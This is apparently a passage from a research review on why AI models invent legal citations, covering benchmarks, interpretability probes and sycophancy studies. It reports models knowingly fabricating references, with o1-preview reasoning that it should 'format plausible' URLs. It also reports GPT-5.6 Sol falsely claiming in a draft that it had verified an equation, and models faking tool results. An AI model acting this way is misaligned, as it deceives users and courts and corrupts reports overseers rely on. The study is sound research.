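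The best-known early test on American cases is *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), by Dahl, Magesh, Suzgun and Ho. Lou and Shin (2026) report in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* that it found error rates from 58% for ChatGPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2 on questions about federal court cases. These rates are mainly of historical interest, but one part of the test is still useful. Dahl and co-authors gave models the reference and year of a real case, asked for its main holding, and counted an error when two answers from the same model disagreed, a method that misses any error the model repeats.

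Liu and colleagues later checked 300 of those answers by hand for their own benchmark. The original method had passed 115 of them, but only 42 of the 300 were right, so at least 73 times a model's two answers agreed and the answer was still wrong. Liu and colleagues favoured answers that had passed, so the sample is not random. Still, errors like these are good evidence for a capability limit, because a model that gives the same false answer twice lacks at least one obvious sign that it is guessing.

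### Eight generations of ChatGPT

Liu and colleagues also ran the most direct test of whether better models invent fewer American cases. They collected real filings that contained AI fabrications, reconstructed prompts that could have produced them, and gave the same 92 prompts to eight ChatGPT models. The models ranged from the first GPT-3.5 version to GPT-5.1, released in late 2025. Each had been the default for free users at some point, so these are the models that people without lawyers were most likely to use.

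One prompt is a request for an objection to a magistrate judge's recommendation that a plaintiff be required to pay the court's filing fee. It lists the plaintiff's reasons, such as a joint bank account that covers only her family's essential expenses, and includes the instruction "Cite relevant cases to support the objection." Like Schwartz's requests in *Mata*, it calls for cases supporting one side, but this kind of dispute is common, so real and helpful cases should be easier to find.

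The eight models produced over 8,000 citations, or about 11 per document. Liu and colleagues checked all of them in CourtListener and Westlaw. They counted only nonexistent cases and mismatched names as fabrications, so overall error rates would be higher.

Early GPT-3.5 models fabricated about 25% of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best version of GPT-4o, from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. Comparing a new model with the best of its predecessors exaggerates the increase a little, because the best result was probably partly luck. But at very roughly a thousand citations per model, the two rates correspond to about a dozen fabrications and about 65. Liu and colleagues estimate that a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in a thousand.

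Better knowledge of case law can explain the fall from 25%. Lack of ability alone doesn't easily explain the rise, because GPT-5.1 is better than GPT-4o at most things. It could still explain the rise if newer models attempt harder citations. GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark cases, and the median case it cited had more than 500 later citations. For GPT-4o models, the median was as low as 105. Newer models also cite more cases per document, and a model will probably use the cases it can recall most reliably before it turns to others.

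This reply has some merit, but obscurity alone can't explain the pattern. The GPT-4o models cited the least famous cases but had the lowest fabrication rate. The citation counts are also an incomplete measure of difficulty, because an invented case has no later citations to count.

A better defence is that the default free model may contain less knowledge than other models of its generation. A company with hundreds of millions of free users has good reason to give them a model that is cheap to run, and a smaller model can reason better than its predecessor while storing fewer cases. If that happened with GPT-5.1, a capability limit would explain the rise after all. Testing this would require giving the same prompts to a larger model from the same generation.

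The rise could also come from training that made the models less likely to leave something out. Lou and Shin cite research in which training models to reason made them worse at abstaining, by 24% on average. The next section looks at such tests. If so, GPT-5.1 might have learned as many cases as GPT-4o but abstain less often when it reaches the limit of what it learned. The Princeton results fit both explanations.

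Measured fabrication rates also depend on what the citations are checked against. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) reports a test in which software compared citations with a registry built from court decisions. When the researchers rebuilt the registry from the same source ten weeks later, the measured fabrication rate on identical text fell from 15–21% to 0.1–1.1%, and the ranking of the four systems changed. Most of the citations first counted as fabricated were real authorities missing from the original registry. Liu and colleagues' results are less vulnerable to this problem because they used Westlaw as well as a free database.

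Another limitation is that the Princeton prompts list the useful facts in numbered points. Lou and Shin argue that legal tests give models questions with the irrelevant facts already removed, which a person without a lawyer may be unable to do. A rambling or incomplete account of the same dispute might produce more fabrications, although nobody seems to have measured this for case citations.

No one appears to have repeated the experiment with models newer than GPT-5.1, which is now about a year old. The best recent evidence comes from tests of other tasks, most of which let the models use search.

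### What search changes

If models fabricate because they lack knowledge or a way to check it, a search tool should remove most of the problem. Early legal products fell well short of that. *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), by Magesh, Surani and co-authors, found the often-quoted error rates of 17% to 33% in commercial research tools that retrieve legal documents before answering. Demir notes that the study used a method fixed in advance, that some of the products were marketed as free of hallucinations, and that general-purpose models in earlier research had failed on at least 58% of queries.

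Retrieval therefore seems to have helped a great deal without solving the problem, though the two sets of figures come from different studies. Both sets count failed queries, while Liu and colleagues counted false citations. An answer with one error among ten citations is a failed query, so comparing the 17% with the 6.57% doesn't show that retrieval makes things worse.

Lawyers still get into trouble with such tools. In October 2026, according to Demir, a federal court dealt with filings by someone who admitted copying legal points from Westlaw's AI tool without checking them. That admission doesn't show how often the tool is wrong.

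Search can fail because a model with a search tool may still write a reference from memory. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) checked the web addresses that ten AI systems cited when answering general research questions. Depending on the system, between 3% and 13% of the addresses were dead and had no copy in the Internet Archive, so they had probably never existed. A few may have been real pages that the archive missed.

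For four of OpenAI's models, every dead address was of this kind. Search engines sometimes return pages that have since disappeared, so a system that copied its addresses from search results should have cited some of those. Rao and colleagues suspect that these models composed the addresses themselves. More searching did not guarantee better results. Google's deep research agent, which runs many searches to write a long report, had the highest rate at 13.3%, while OpenAI's equivalent had 3.5%.

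Rao and colleagues then gave three models an 83-line program that tests whether an address works, and let them correct their answers. The share of dead addresses fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some addresses remained uncertain because websites block automated visitors. Even so, GPT-5.1, which did worse than GPT-4o in the Princeton test, could avoid nearly all of its confirmed dead links once it had an easy way to check them.

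A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, did much worse with the same program. It ran the checks but proposed addresses that the program had already flagged, and 48 invented addresses remained after as many as 14 rounds of correction. This case is hard to fit into the three explanations. The model had an explicit warning, so it did not lack information, but it seems to have been too weak to act on the warning, which is also an inability.

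The most recent results are from November 2026, when *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) tested 33 models on 500 questions drawn from real Thai court decisions. The models answered once from memory and once with a tool for searching Thai statutes as they stood on the date of each decision. Without the tool, only five open-weight models (models anyone can download) could recall any Thai law. With it, 27 of the 33 models scored higher.

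If the models are limited by capability, search should produce an improvement like this, since a model that doesn't remember the law can look it up. But the scores are based on the verdict and the reasoning, so they don't measure how many invented citations search prevented. The highest score was 7.78 out of 10, and the other six models did worse with search than without it. A search tool also helps only if its database contains the right law. In a separate test of 13 open-weight models, scores fell by 0.79 points when a question depended on a repealed provision and the models received only current law.

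The Thai test has another limit as evidence about court filings because it covers statutes, which were much easier than precedents in the Japanese study. American case law is also scattered across free and commercial databases, so a search may miss a real case. Search should still reduce the number of invented cases, since a model that finds the right record can copy the reference.

### Why not say "I don't know"?

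Kalai and colleagues point out that hallucination is inevitable only for models that have had just the first stage of training, because models can learn to abstain in later stages. Having no real case to cite therefore can't fully explain why an assistant gives a false citation.

Their explanation for why assistants keep guessing is that the usual tests reward it. Suppose a model is 20% sure of a citation. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, guessing is worth 0.2 points on average and abstaining is worth 0. If a wrong answer costs three points, the guess is worth

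0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2

With this penalty, the model does far better by abstaining, and guessing helps only when it is more than 75% sure. The model's knowledge is the same in both calculations, so this half of the argument is about a model that could have abstained but learned to guess, not about inability.

Kalai and colleagues give an example using SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 24% of them correctly and 75% incorrectly, and almost never declined. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined the other 52%. The similar share of correct answers suggests that the two models' factual knowledge was probably about equal. Their error rates differed almost entirely because o4-mini guessed more often. It would still rank first on a scoreboard that counts only correct answers.

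The 2026 version adds an experiment with four larger models. Kalai and colleagues had each model answer the same questions twice and compare its answers, and kept the first answer only if the two agreed. For GPT-5, their scores imply that wrong answers fell from 44% of questions to 14%, while right answers fell only from 49% to 42%. Asking twice therefore caught many of GPT-5's errors without teaching it any new facts.

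Claims about what a real case decided may be harder to screen this way, given how often agreement was misleading in the answers that Liu and colleagues rechecked. Two vague descriptions of a holding can easily agree. The method might work better on the volume and page of an invented case, because two guessed page numbers will rarely match.

The researchers also told the models how they would score errors. All four declined more often as the penalty for errors rose, but not often enough. When the scoring was equivalent to gaining one point for a right answer and losing three for an error, each model scored below zero, which is worse than if it had declined every question. This means that fewer than three-quarters of the answers it gave were right. The models can evidently control how much they guess, at least to some extent. But they also misjudge how likely they are to be right, and that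 may be a real inability.

Kalai and colleagues show that common tests favour a model that guesses, so developers who added a useful safeguard would see their headline results fall. It is less certain that this scoring causes models to guess, because the researchers did not train one model under each scoring rule and compare the two. Other parts of training could also cause guessing, including feedback from people who prefer confident answers.

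A model drafting a brief has more ways to avoid guessing than one taking a quiz. It can rely on a few famous cases that it remembers well, state the legal rule without naming a case, or leave a marked gap for the lawyer to fill. It needs no additional legal knowledge to do any of these, but it does need some idea of which citations are doubtful so that it can choose which to leave out.

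## Do models assert authorities they have grounds to doubt?

Researchers have tested whether models can tell which of their citations are doubtful. They have questioned the models again, examined their internal activity, and read the reasoning that some models write before answering. They often find signs that a reference is false, but it is much harder to show that the model could use those signs, or that it gave the reference in spite of them.

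### Wrong, overconfident, indifferent or lying

Suppose a lawyer asks for a case holding that bankruptcy pauses a time limit, and the model names one that doesn't exist. The model may be wrong because everything it learned makes the case look real. It may be overconfident, treating the case as certain when it has only an even chance of being real. It may be indifferent to the truth and write whatever looks like a suitable citation. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called this attitude "bullshit" and distinguished it from lying, because a liar has to keep track of the truth. Or, in the case closest to lying, the model may represent the case as unreal and cite it anyway.

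The brief looks the same in every version, so the evidence has to come from somewhere else:

| State of the model | What would show it |
|---|---|
| Wrong | A lookup finds no such case (this leaves the other three open) |
| Overconfident | Over many citations, the model's stated or implied confidence exceeds the share that are right |
| Indifferent to truth | The model carries a sign that separates real cases from invented ones, but the sign makes no difference to what it cites |
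| Asserting what it represents as false | The model treats the case as unreal in its reasoning or in other answers, yet presents it to the user as real |

A model's confidence is dishonest if the model is lying, indifferent to the truth, or overconfident despite signs of doubt it could have used. A model that is wrong and has no such signs has hit a capability limit, and it can still be honest even if it is badly overconfident.

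### Asking for the authors again

Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, tested whether a model's other answers can reveal that a reference is false. They asked six models for five existing books or articles on each of 200 computer science topics, then searched the web for the exact titles. GPT-4 invented 46.8% of its 1,000 titles and ChatGPT 59.6%.

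The researchers then asked each model about its own titles in fresh conversations. They asked direct questions, such as whether the work existed, ten times each. They also asked an indirect question, who had written the work, three times and had the model compare the lists of names. They took the idea from police interviews, in which detectives question witnesses separately and check whether the details match. The names should stay the same if the model is recalling a real article, but will probably change each time if it made up the title.

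How well each question worked was measured by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen real reference looks more genuine on the test than a randomly chosen invented one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. For GPT-4, asking about authors scored 0.878 and the best direct question scored 0.887. For ChatGPT, asking about authors worked better than asking directly. The ChatGPT tested was from the GPT-3.5 generation, like the one that assured Schwartz that *Varghese* was real, so a direct question was probably a poor way to detect any doubt the model had.

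The method fails when an invented title resembles a real one. GPT-4 made up *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and credited it all three times to Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. An invented case with a name similar to a famous case's might also pass.

Agrawal and colleagues conclude that a model can in a sense "know" when it is inventing references, and that the fault may lie more in how it generates text than in what it learned. The inconsistent author lists are weak support for this because, like DeepSeek-V3's three birthdays for Adam Kalai, they show up only when separate answers are compared. GPT-4's answers when asked directly whether a reference exists are better evidence. A model that reasons before answering could check its own citations the same way.

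The researchers also separate honesty from truth. They wanted to know whether a reference had any basis in the training text, not whether it was correct. A model that repeats a wrong page number it learned from a lawyer's brief is wrong but honest.

### Recognising a name

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced what makes Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, answer or decline a question. They worked with "features", patterns of internal activity that they could link to a concept. Some features push the model towards saying it can't answer, and these seem to be active by default when a user asks a question. Names that the model recognises activate "known answer" features, which suppress these default features.

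The model said basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays. When asked about the unfamiliar name Michael Batkin, it apologised and said it had no record of him. When the researchers activated the known-answer features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport. When they suppressed those features for Jordan, it sometimes expressed uncertainty. In earlier work, researchers had switched refusals on and off in a similar way for the names of players, films, songs and cities.

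The researchers then asked the model for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. When asked for a paper by the less famous Josh Batson, it declined. The known-answer features were weakly active for Karpathy, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined the Karpathy question too. The model had apparently recognised Karpathy and treated that as knowing his papers.

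This looks more like a mistake than dishonesty, because the model's warning signal didn't activate. A similar failure might explain why models misquote famous cases. A model that recognises *Chambers v. NASCO* could produce a quotation from it without having memorised the wording, though nobody has traced this in a legal example.

The evidence comes from a few hand-picked prompts on one model. The researchers had to change the features by unusually large amounts to get interesting effects, and activating the features for unknown names was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. They think they found only part of the mechanism.

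### Signs in the parts of a reference

Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, looked for signs of error in each part of a reference separately. They had nine open-weight models write 108,000 computer science references from memory and checked the title, authors, year, venue and DOI (a permanent identifier for an article). Author lists were the least accurate part, and no model got much more than a fifth of them right. Accuracy fell sharply after the first two references in a list. If the same is true of legal citations, repeated requests for "more cases", like Schwartz's, are especially risky.

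For one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the researchers recorded internal activity as it processed each finished reference, then trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict from that activity whether a given part of the reference was wrong. Probes tested on the same part of other references had AUCs of 0.81 to 0.92. When a probe for one part was tested on another, such as a title probe on author lists, the AUC fell to between 0.46 and 0.59, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The model therefore doesn't seem to have a general marker for fake references that these probes could find.

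Some of the probes may also have detected something simpler than doubt. The probe for years worked best at the second of the model's 64 layers, which is very early for the model to have recalled anything about the article. This probe may just have learned which years the model tends to get wrong.

Chen and colleagues also tried to show that the signals affect what the model writes. For each part of a reference, they picked between 30 and 224 neurons, out of about 1.77 million, whose activity was associated with errors in that part. Switching off the title neurons raised the share of correct titles from 76.3% to 82.8%, and switching off the author neurons raised the share of correct author lists from 17.5% to 23.7%. But switching off the year and venue neurons made those parts less accurate. Each condition covered only about 100 references, so each gain amounts to about six references.

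Amplifying the neurons fourfold reduced accuracy in all five parts, which the researchers consider their clearest evidence of cause and effect. But they did not amplify randomly chosen neurons for comparison, so the damage could be general. Amplifying even the title neurons left the model with no correct author lists. The probes are decent evidence that a model's activity contains information about its errors, but the evidence for specific "hallucination neurons" is much weaker.

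### When the right answer is in there

Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, asked whether a model that gives a wrong answer has the right one somewhere inside. They gave 500 factual questions to each of eight open-weight models and later repeated the work on five more. At each step, a model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score, and here it picks the highest. If *z* is the score just before the model answers, the margin is

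*M* = *z*(right answer) − *z*(strongest rival)

and the model starts on the right answer only when *M* is above zero.

For questions that a model got wrong, the researchers used three methods of reading the model's activity to check whether the right answer had scored above similar wrong ones earlier in the computation. It had in 23% to 43% of the failures, depending on the method and the model, compared with 10% to 15% for a control probe trained on random labels. The three methods often disagreed about which failures these were, and all three found the right answer in only 10% to 16%.

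In the eight original models, raising the right answer's score to a level typical of the model's successes made its first token rank highest in 83% to 92% of failures, but the whole answer came out right in only 30% to 38%. This method can't serve as a fix because it requires already knowing the right answer. Failures in which the right answer was readable were, if anything, slightly harder to repair, so a readable answer doesn't mean the model had almost given it.

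Ruscio and Thompson warn against treating what they read out as the model's belief. They also withdrew an earlier version's conclusion that models fall into two types, after finding that their code had processed the final internal state twice. Their result matters most for citations where a right answer exists, such as the correct page of a real case. We can learn little from it about requests like Schwartz's, where there was probably no real case to find.

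### A readable signal need not be a belief

A probe that predicts false citations shows that the network contains information about which citations are false, but perhaps nothing else in the network responds to that information. In that case, only the researchers have grounds for doubt, just as a blood test can reveal an illness that the patient knows nothing about. This possibility is a good objection to most claims that models "know" they are fabricating.

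Researchers can test whether a signal inside a model affects its answers by changing the signal and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes. Anthropic researchers did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, and its refusals do seem to depend on whether it recognises a name. But in the Karpathy example, the signal the model used was mistaken, so the example doesn't show dishonest confidence, which requires an accurate signal that is available to the model when it answers. GPT-4's answers about its own references come closer, because the model could report its doubt when asked.

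Whether or not a model's doubts count as beliefs, users and developers want those doubts to affect what it tells them. If a model has an accurate signal that never reaches its answers, that is a fault worth fixing. Courts hold lawyers to a comparable standard under Rule 11, considering whether they made a reasonable inquiry and not only whether they knew that a case was fake. Still, "dishonest" is too strong a word for a model whose doubts show up only in a researcher's probe.

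### What models do when no holding fits

A model's behaviour is easier to interpret when the test offers a clear way to abstain. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir tested models on 5,314 passages from US court opinions. Each passage cited a case for a holding, which Demir had blanked out. The models could choose one of five holdings or answer that none was right. In 1,670 items, Demir had replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, so "none" was the right answer.

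The test covered six ordinary language models and four "decision models", a new kind of system that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. The table shows the six language models and Jev, the most cautious decision model.

| Model | Picked a holding when none was right | Abstained when the right one was there |
|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 (decision model) | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.8% | 4.2% |
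| GLM 5.3 Flash | 61.6% | 7.0% |
| Mistral Small 2603 | 65.1% | 7.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.6% | 2.1% |

All the language models abstained more often when the right holding was missing, so they were detecting some sign of its absence. The figures imply that between about 67% and 87% of their abstentions were correct, compared with 55% for Jev. The language models seem to have needed strong evidence before abstaining. That makes sense if the aim is to get as many items right as possible, but not if a wrong citation is much worse than an unnecessary search.

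Caution can also add many unnecessary abstentions while preventing few errors. Jev picked a holding less often than Gemini when none was right, but it was worse at choosing the right one when there was one. Over the whole test, Jev gave about 960 wrong holdings and Gemini about 1,000, while Jev abstained unnecessarily about 800 more times. Combining two models worked better. When Demir accepted Gemini's answer only if a decision model called pplx-decider agreed, wrong citations fell from 18.4% of items to 9.4%, though the share of items sent to a person unnecessarily rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

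In a pilot, Demir also had GPT-6 Luna state its confidence, which averaged 91% on items where it wrongly picked a holding. An average over only mistakes would look bad even for a well-calibrated model, so the overall gap between confidence and accuracy is a better measure. That gap was 29 percentage points for GPT-6 Luna, compared with seven and eight for two decision models on the same items. This is good evidence of overconfidence, but it doesn't show that the model had a more accurate estimate that it failed to report.

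The test differs from legal drafting in ways that could make it overstate or understate the problem. Every holding listed was real, so the test is better evidence about misrepresented authorities than about invented cases. The language models were mostly cheap ones running with little reasoning, and better models might do better. The models were also asked which holding the court gave, which implies that it was on the list. On the other hand, they could answer "none", an option that a lawyer asking a chatbot for cases may not offer. Even an explicit instruction to stop may not be enough. Demir cites a study in which researchers told models to stop if they had no factual basis for a legal argument, and most of the models made an argument anyway.

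### Made-up references in o1's reasoning

The most direct evidence that a model knowingly invented references comes from OpenAI's first reasoning models, which write out a "chain of thought" before they answer. OpenAI (2024) searched these chains of thought for deception in its September 2024 system card for o1-preview, a report on the model's safety tests. It ran 102,443 artificial prompts through the model and had GPT-4o look for answers that the model's own reasoning contradicted.

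GPT-4o flagged 811 responses, or 0.79% of all responses. OpenAI classed 389 of them (0.38% of all responses) as "intentional hallucinations", in which the reasoning contained some evidence that the model was aware the answer was wrong. It classed another 183 as unintentional and 18 as overconfident. The intentional ones mostly came from requests for articles, websites, books or similar sources that the model couldn't look up.

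In OpenAI's example, a user who had been discussing brownie recipes asked for more references. The model's reasoning included the words "cannot retrieve actual URLs, so should format plausible ones". The model then gave the user a dozen references with links and descriptions, without disclosing that it could not retrieve URLs. According to OpenAI, the references did not exist.

OpenAI (2024) reported much lower numbers in December, in the card for the full o1 model. GPT-4o flagged 180 responses, and 43 of them (0.04% of all responses) were intentional hallucinations, again mostly invented references. The drop could be a real improvement, but OpenAI used different categories, and the card describes the responses as o1's in one place and o1-preview's in another. The new example is also less convincing. OpenAI writes that the model's reasoning suggests it knew it could not find references on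 X-ray optics, but the printed excerpt doesn't show this.

These percentages probably understate how often the problem affects people who ask for sources, because most prompts don't ask for any. OpenAI didn't publish how many do, but suppose, for illustration, that 1% did and that at least half of the 389 cases came from them. Between 19% and 38% of those requests would then have produced knowingly invented references. For the December figures, the range would be about 2% to 4%.

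GPT-4o's judgments are also uncertain. It was 92% accurate on a small set of examples, but because so few responses were deceptive, many of its flags could still be wrong. A false-alarm rate of only 0.2% would account for about 200 of the 811 flags in September. GPT-4o may also have missed cases, since a model can invent a reference without writing down any doubt.

OpenAI was somewhat reassured to find no case in which the model deceived users for any reason other than satisfying their request. *Why is o1 so deceptive*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, finds this unconvincing, because the model would surely have said, if asked, that the user wanted real references. A reply on the same page points out that one of the websites in the brownie answer is real and has many brownie recipes. GPT-4o also seemed to think the link was real. The model may therefore have thought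 its links had a fair chance of working.

The reply makes it less likely that the model was lying, in the sense of representing each link as false, but the answer still wasn't honest. The model had written that it couldn't retrieve real links, then offered plausible ones without telling the user. This fits indifference to truth better than the other three descriptions, and it is misalignment on any reasonable definition.

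### What newer system cards report

Newer system cards describe related behaviour. OpenAI's deception tests for GPT-5.4 Thinking include one called "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", a behaviour that OpenAI's earlier research had found in GPT-5.1 Thinking. The name suggests that the model called a calculator to avoid citing sources, which would be a different problem from inventing references.

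Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, separates factual errors from "input hallucinations", which occur when a prompt refers to a missing attachment or calls for a tool the model doesn't have. Tests for input hallucinations are useful here because the grounds for doubt can be seen without examining the model's internals. A model is in much the same position when a lawyer gives it a link it can't open, as may have happened in *Concord*.

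According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on the card, Mythos Preview avoided inventing anything in 84.8% of the prompts that called for a missing tool, compared with 35.1% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 26.0% for the newer Opus 4.6. The earlier models often wrote fake tool calls and results, as if they had run a command or searched a database. Mythos Preview usually said that it lacked the tool and suggested an alternative.

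This kind of honesty doesn't always improve with each new model. It dropped from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 but improved a great deal with Mythos Preview. The models only had to notice that a tool was missing, so a lack of knowledge is a poor explanation for the earlier failures.

Models still sometimes falsely claim to have checked something. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that in coding tasks GPT-5.6 exceeds users' requests more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely. In one incident during testing, GPT-5.6 Sol edited a research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified, although it apparently had not been. This resembles ChatGPT's claim to have double-checked *Varghese*, but it is harder to attribute to a model's confusion about its own abilities because GPT-5.6 is far more capable.

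### Dishonest, or badly calibrated?

A judge who reads a citation takes it as a claim that the case exists, so an unmarked guess in a brief misleads people even if training rewarded guessing. A student who guesses on a multiple-choice exam, by contrast, isn't lying, because everyone knows the exam rewards guessing. The model is just badly calibrated if training removed its doubts, but it is dishonest if training taught it to answer as though it had none.

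One of Demir's experiments shows that a model's doubts can survive training. He trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on 10,000 items with the correct answers, including "none" where no holding fitted. The model became much more likely to pick a holding, even when none fitted. Its abstention rate on items with a fitting holding fell from 58.1% to 7.2%, while the rate at which it wrongly picked a holding on items without one rose from 21.8% to 38.1%.

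Yet the probabilities behind its choices had improved a lot. The AUC for telling items with a right answer from items without one rose from 0.658 to 0.889, and the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy fell from about 50 percentage points to about two. Although well calibrated, the trained model still picked a holding in more than a third of the cases where none was right, because it had to give one answer and chose the most likely one. A reader who saw only that answer could not tell how uncertain it was.

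This training did not penalise abstention, since "none" earned full credit when it was correct. Training that gives no credit for abstaining would presumably make a model commit to an answer even more often, and might also make its probabilities less reliable. Researchers could test this for case citations by having an open-weight model write them before and after it is trained as an assistant, then checking whether signs of fabrication get weaker or merely stop affecting the answers. Nobody seems to have published such a test for case law.

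## Do models invent authority because the user wants it?

A model that presents doubtful authorities as real is being sycophantic only if it does so more readily when the user wants a particular answer. Experiments show that models often build on false statements in a prompt, and that some kinds of request produce far more invented references than others. But nobody seems to have shown that a model invents more cases for a lawyer who needs them than for a student who is curious.

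### Where advocacy ends

Ordinary advocacy, whether by a lawyer or a model, includes choosing the most helpful real cases, reading them generously and playing down the rest. The duty not to mislead the court limits this. American ethics rules forbid lawyers to make false statements of law and require them to disclose a controlling decision that goes directly against their client if the other side has missed it.

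A model drafting a brief writes for a judge, who expects the brief to be one-sided, but its answer also has to tell the lawyer how strong the argument is. It can write the best possible argument that bankruptcy pauses a time limit and still tell the lawyer that it found no case accepting that argument. Advocacy becomes sycophancy when the lawyer's wish for support leads the model to say that support exists.

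*Large Legal Fictions*, the 2024 study by Dahl and co-authors, counts a model as sycophantic only if it agrees with user beliefs or preferences that it would reject as wrong without the user's prompting. If a model invents a case that helps the user but has no way of telling that the case isn't real, that is a capability limit rather than sycophancy.

*Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) identifies five ways of measuring sycophancy, including giving the user a persona, asking "Are you sure?" and slipping misleading words into a question. The paper points out that some of these don't distinguish sycophancy from ordinary fragility, and it recommends milder terms such as "agreeableness bias" unless researchers measure how people perceive the answers. The legal studies vary just as much, so their results can't simply be combined.

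Some evidence suggests that larger models are better able to tell when a user is wrong. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) wrote conversations in which a user makes a factual claim, such as which branch of the military someone served in, and the assistant agrees. They then trained probes to detect whether the claim was false, and the probes made fewer errors on larger models. But Wu and Wei wrote the assistant's replies themselves, so the result doesn't show that a model would agree with a user despite its own evidence that the user is wrong.

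### Questions with a false premise

Dahl and co-authors asked four models questions that assumed something untrue. Some asked about a named judge's dissent in a real case, although the judge had not written one. Others asked what year a Supreme Court case was overruled, although it never had been. A model passed if it did anything other than supply the requested information. The table gives the share of the 1,000 questions in each column that each model failed.

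| Model | Invented dissent, Supreme Court | Invented dissent, appeals courts | Invented overruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 69.1% | 84.2% | 53.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 33.8% | 40.8% | 82.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 99.0% | 98.3% | 100% |
| Llama 2 | 0.0% | 2.1% | 2.7% |

All four models are long out of date, so the rates are only of historical interest. Llama 2's near-perfect score still shows a weakness in this kind of test, because the model often passed by saying that the case or the judge did not exist when both were real. It got 30% of answers wrong when asked whether real Supreme Court cases existed, and all of them wrong after seeing a few worked examples.

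Ignorance explains GPT-4's failures at least as well as sycophancy does, although they look more like sycophancy. GPT-4 was wrong 80% of the time when asked who wrote the majority opinion in a Supreme Court case, and 81% of the time when asked for the year of a real overruling. A model that knows so little about who wrote an opinion is unlikely to know whether a particular justice dissented from it. GPT-4 should have said that it didn't know, but there is little evidence that it knew the premise was false and went along with it anyway. Nothing in the questions suggested that the user hoped for a dissent, either. Dahl and co-authors allow for this reading, describing the behaviour as either a kind of sycophancy or a general cognitive error.

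They also ask whether a model should be "skeptical of its prompt or sycophantic to it", and suggest that the answer may differ between people without lawyers and sophisticated lawyers, who are less easily misled. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) recommends that a model correct a false premise and ask for the missing facts. That seems right for lawyers too, because the lawyer in *Mata* started from a mistaken idea of the law.

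People without lawyers are probably more at risk. Lou and Shin think the most worrying outcome, and probably the most likely, is that a model accepts a user's mistaken legal premise and builds on it. They cite research in which models given incomplete prompts silently filled in the missing information 41.1% of the time.

### A client with the wrong theory

*DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi et al., 2026) tested 26 models on a task closer to legal practice, interviewing a client who misunderstands their own case. Twenty-five legal experts turned 461 Chinese and US court decisions into paired accounts of what the client believed and what the court found. The two accounts differed on about 69% of the 5,532 facts. Another model played the client and was given only the client's account. The model under test could question the client for up to ten turns and then wrote a legal memo, which a panel of AI judges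 compared with the court's findings.

One client was a factory worker who had signed a settlement for 4,000 yuan on leaving hospital after an injury. The worker thought the agreement was invalid because of pressure from the factory. The appeal court cancelled the agreement, but for gross unfairness, since the worker had signed before anyone assessed the disability and for far less than the law provided. A good adviser would have replaced the client's theory with gross unfairness. Olmo-3-32B-Think, an open-weight model, kept the client's theory and misreported the payment as 40,000 yuan.

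Two of the scores are relevant to sycophancy. *Fact coverage* is the share of the facts that the model collected, and *fact resolution* is the share that it also handled correctly in the memo, for example by correcting the client's version. GPT-5.5, the best model overall, scored 83.7% on coverage and 58.3% on resolution. Zhang, Shi and colleagues treat high coverage with low resolution as a sign of sycophancy, because the model has accepted the client's story without testing it. They conclude that models can follow the client's framing or "invent support for a client-favorable theory".

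In the first of two case studies, a dispute over performance pay, Claude Opus 4.6 collected 95% of the facts and made no unsupported claims. But it handled only 10% of the facts correctly, because it pursued the client's theory of underpaid wages without checking whether the client was entitled to the bonus. In the second, a dispute over an online report, Kimi K2.6 interviewed a client who gave short, evasive answers. It filled the gaps by assuming that the report was fabricated and that the client's child could be identified from a photo. This is the closer parallel to inventing a case, because both assumptions helped the client.

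The difference between the two scores could also come from weak legal reasoning. GPT-5.5's resolution score was about 70% of its coverage score, while Olmo-3-32B-Think's was about 42%. A model with less legal knowledge is less able to correct a client, whether or not it tends to please users. The researchers also didn't present the same facts as coming from a neutral person or the other party, so they can't show that the client's wishes changed the analysis.

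The results for different client personalities are just as hard to interpret. The researchers replayed every case with cooperative, dependent, withdrawn and adversarial clients. The model's scores fell less with clients who challenged it than with clients who deferred to it or said little. If the scores fell because the model was giving way to clients, one might expect the largest drop with those who pushed back. But deferential and reticent clients also reveal less, which lowers the scores for a different reason.

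The researchers checked the memos' claims against the interviews and did not count invented cases. The benchmark is good evidence that models often leave a client's mistaken story uncorrected, but much weaker evidence about why lawyers receive fabricated citations.

### Altered legal sources

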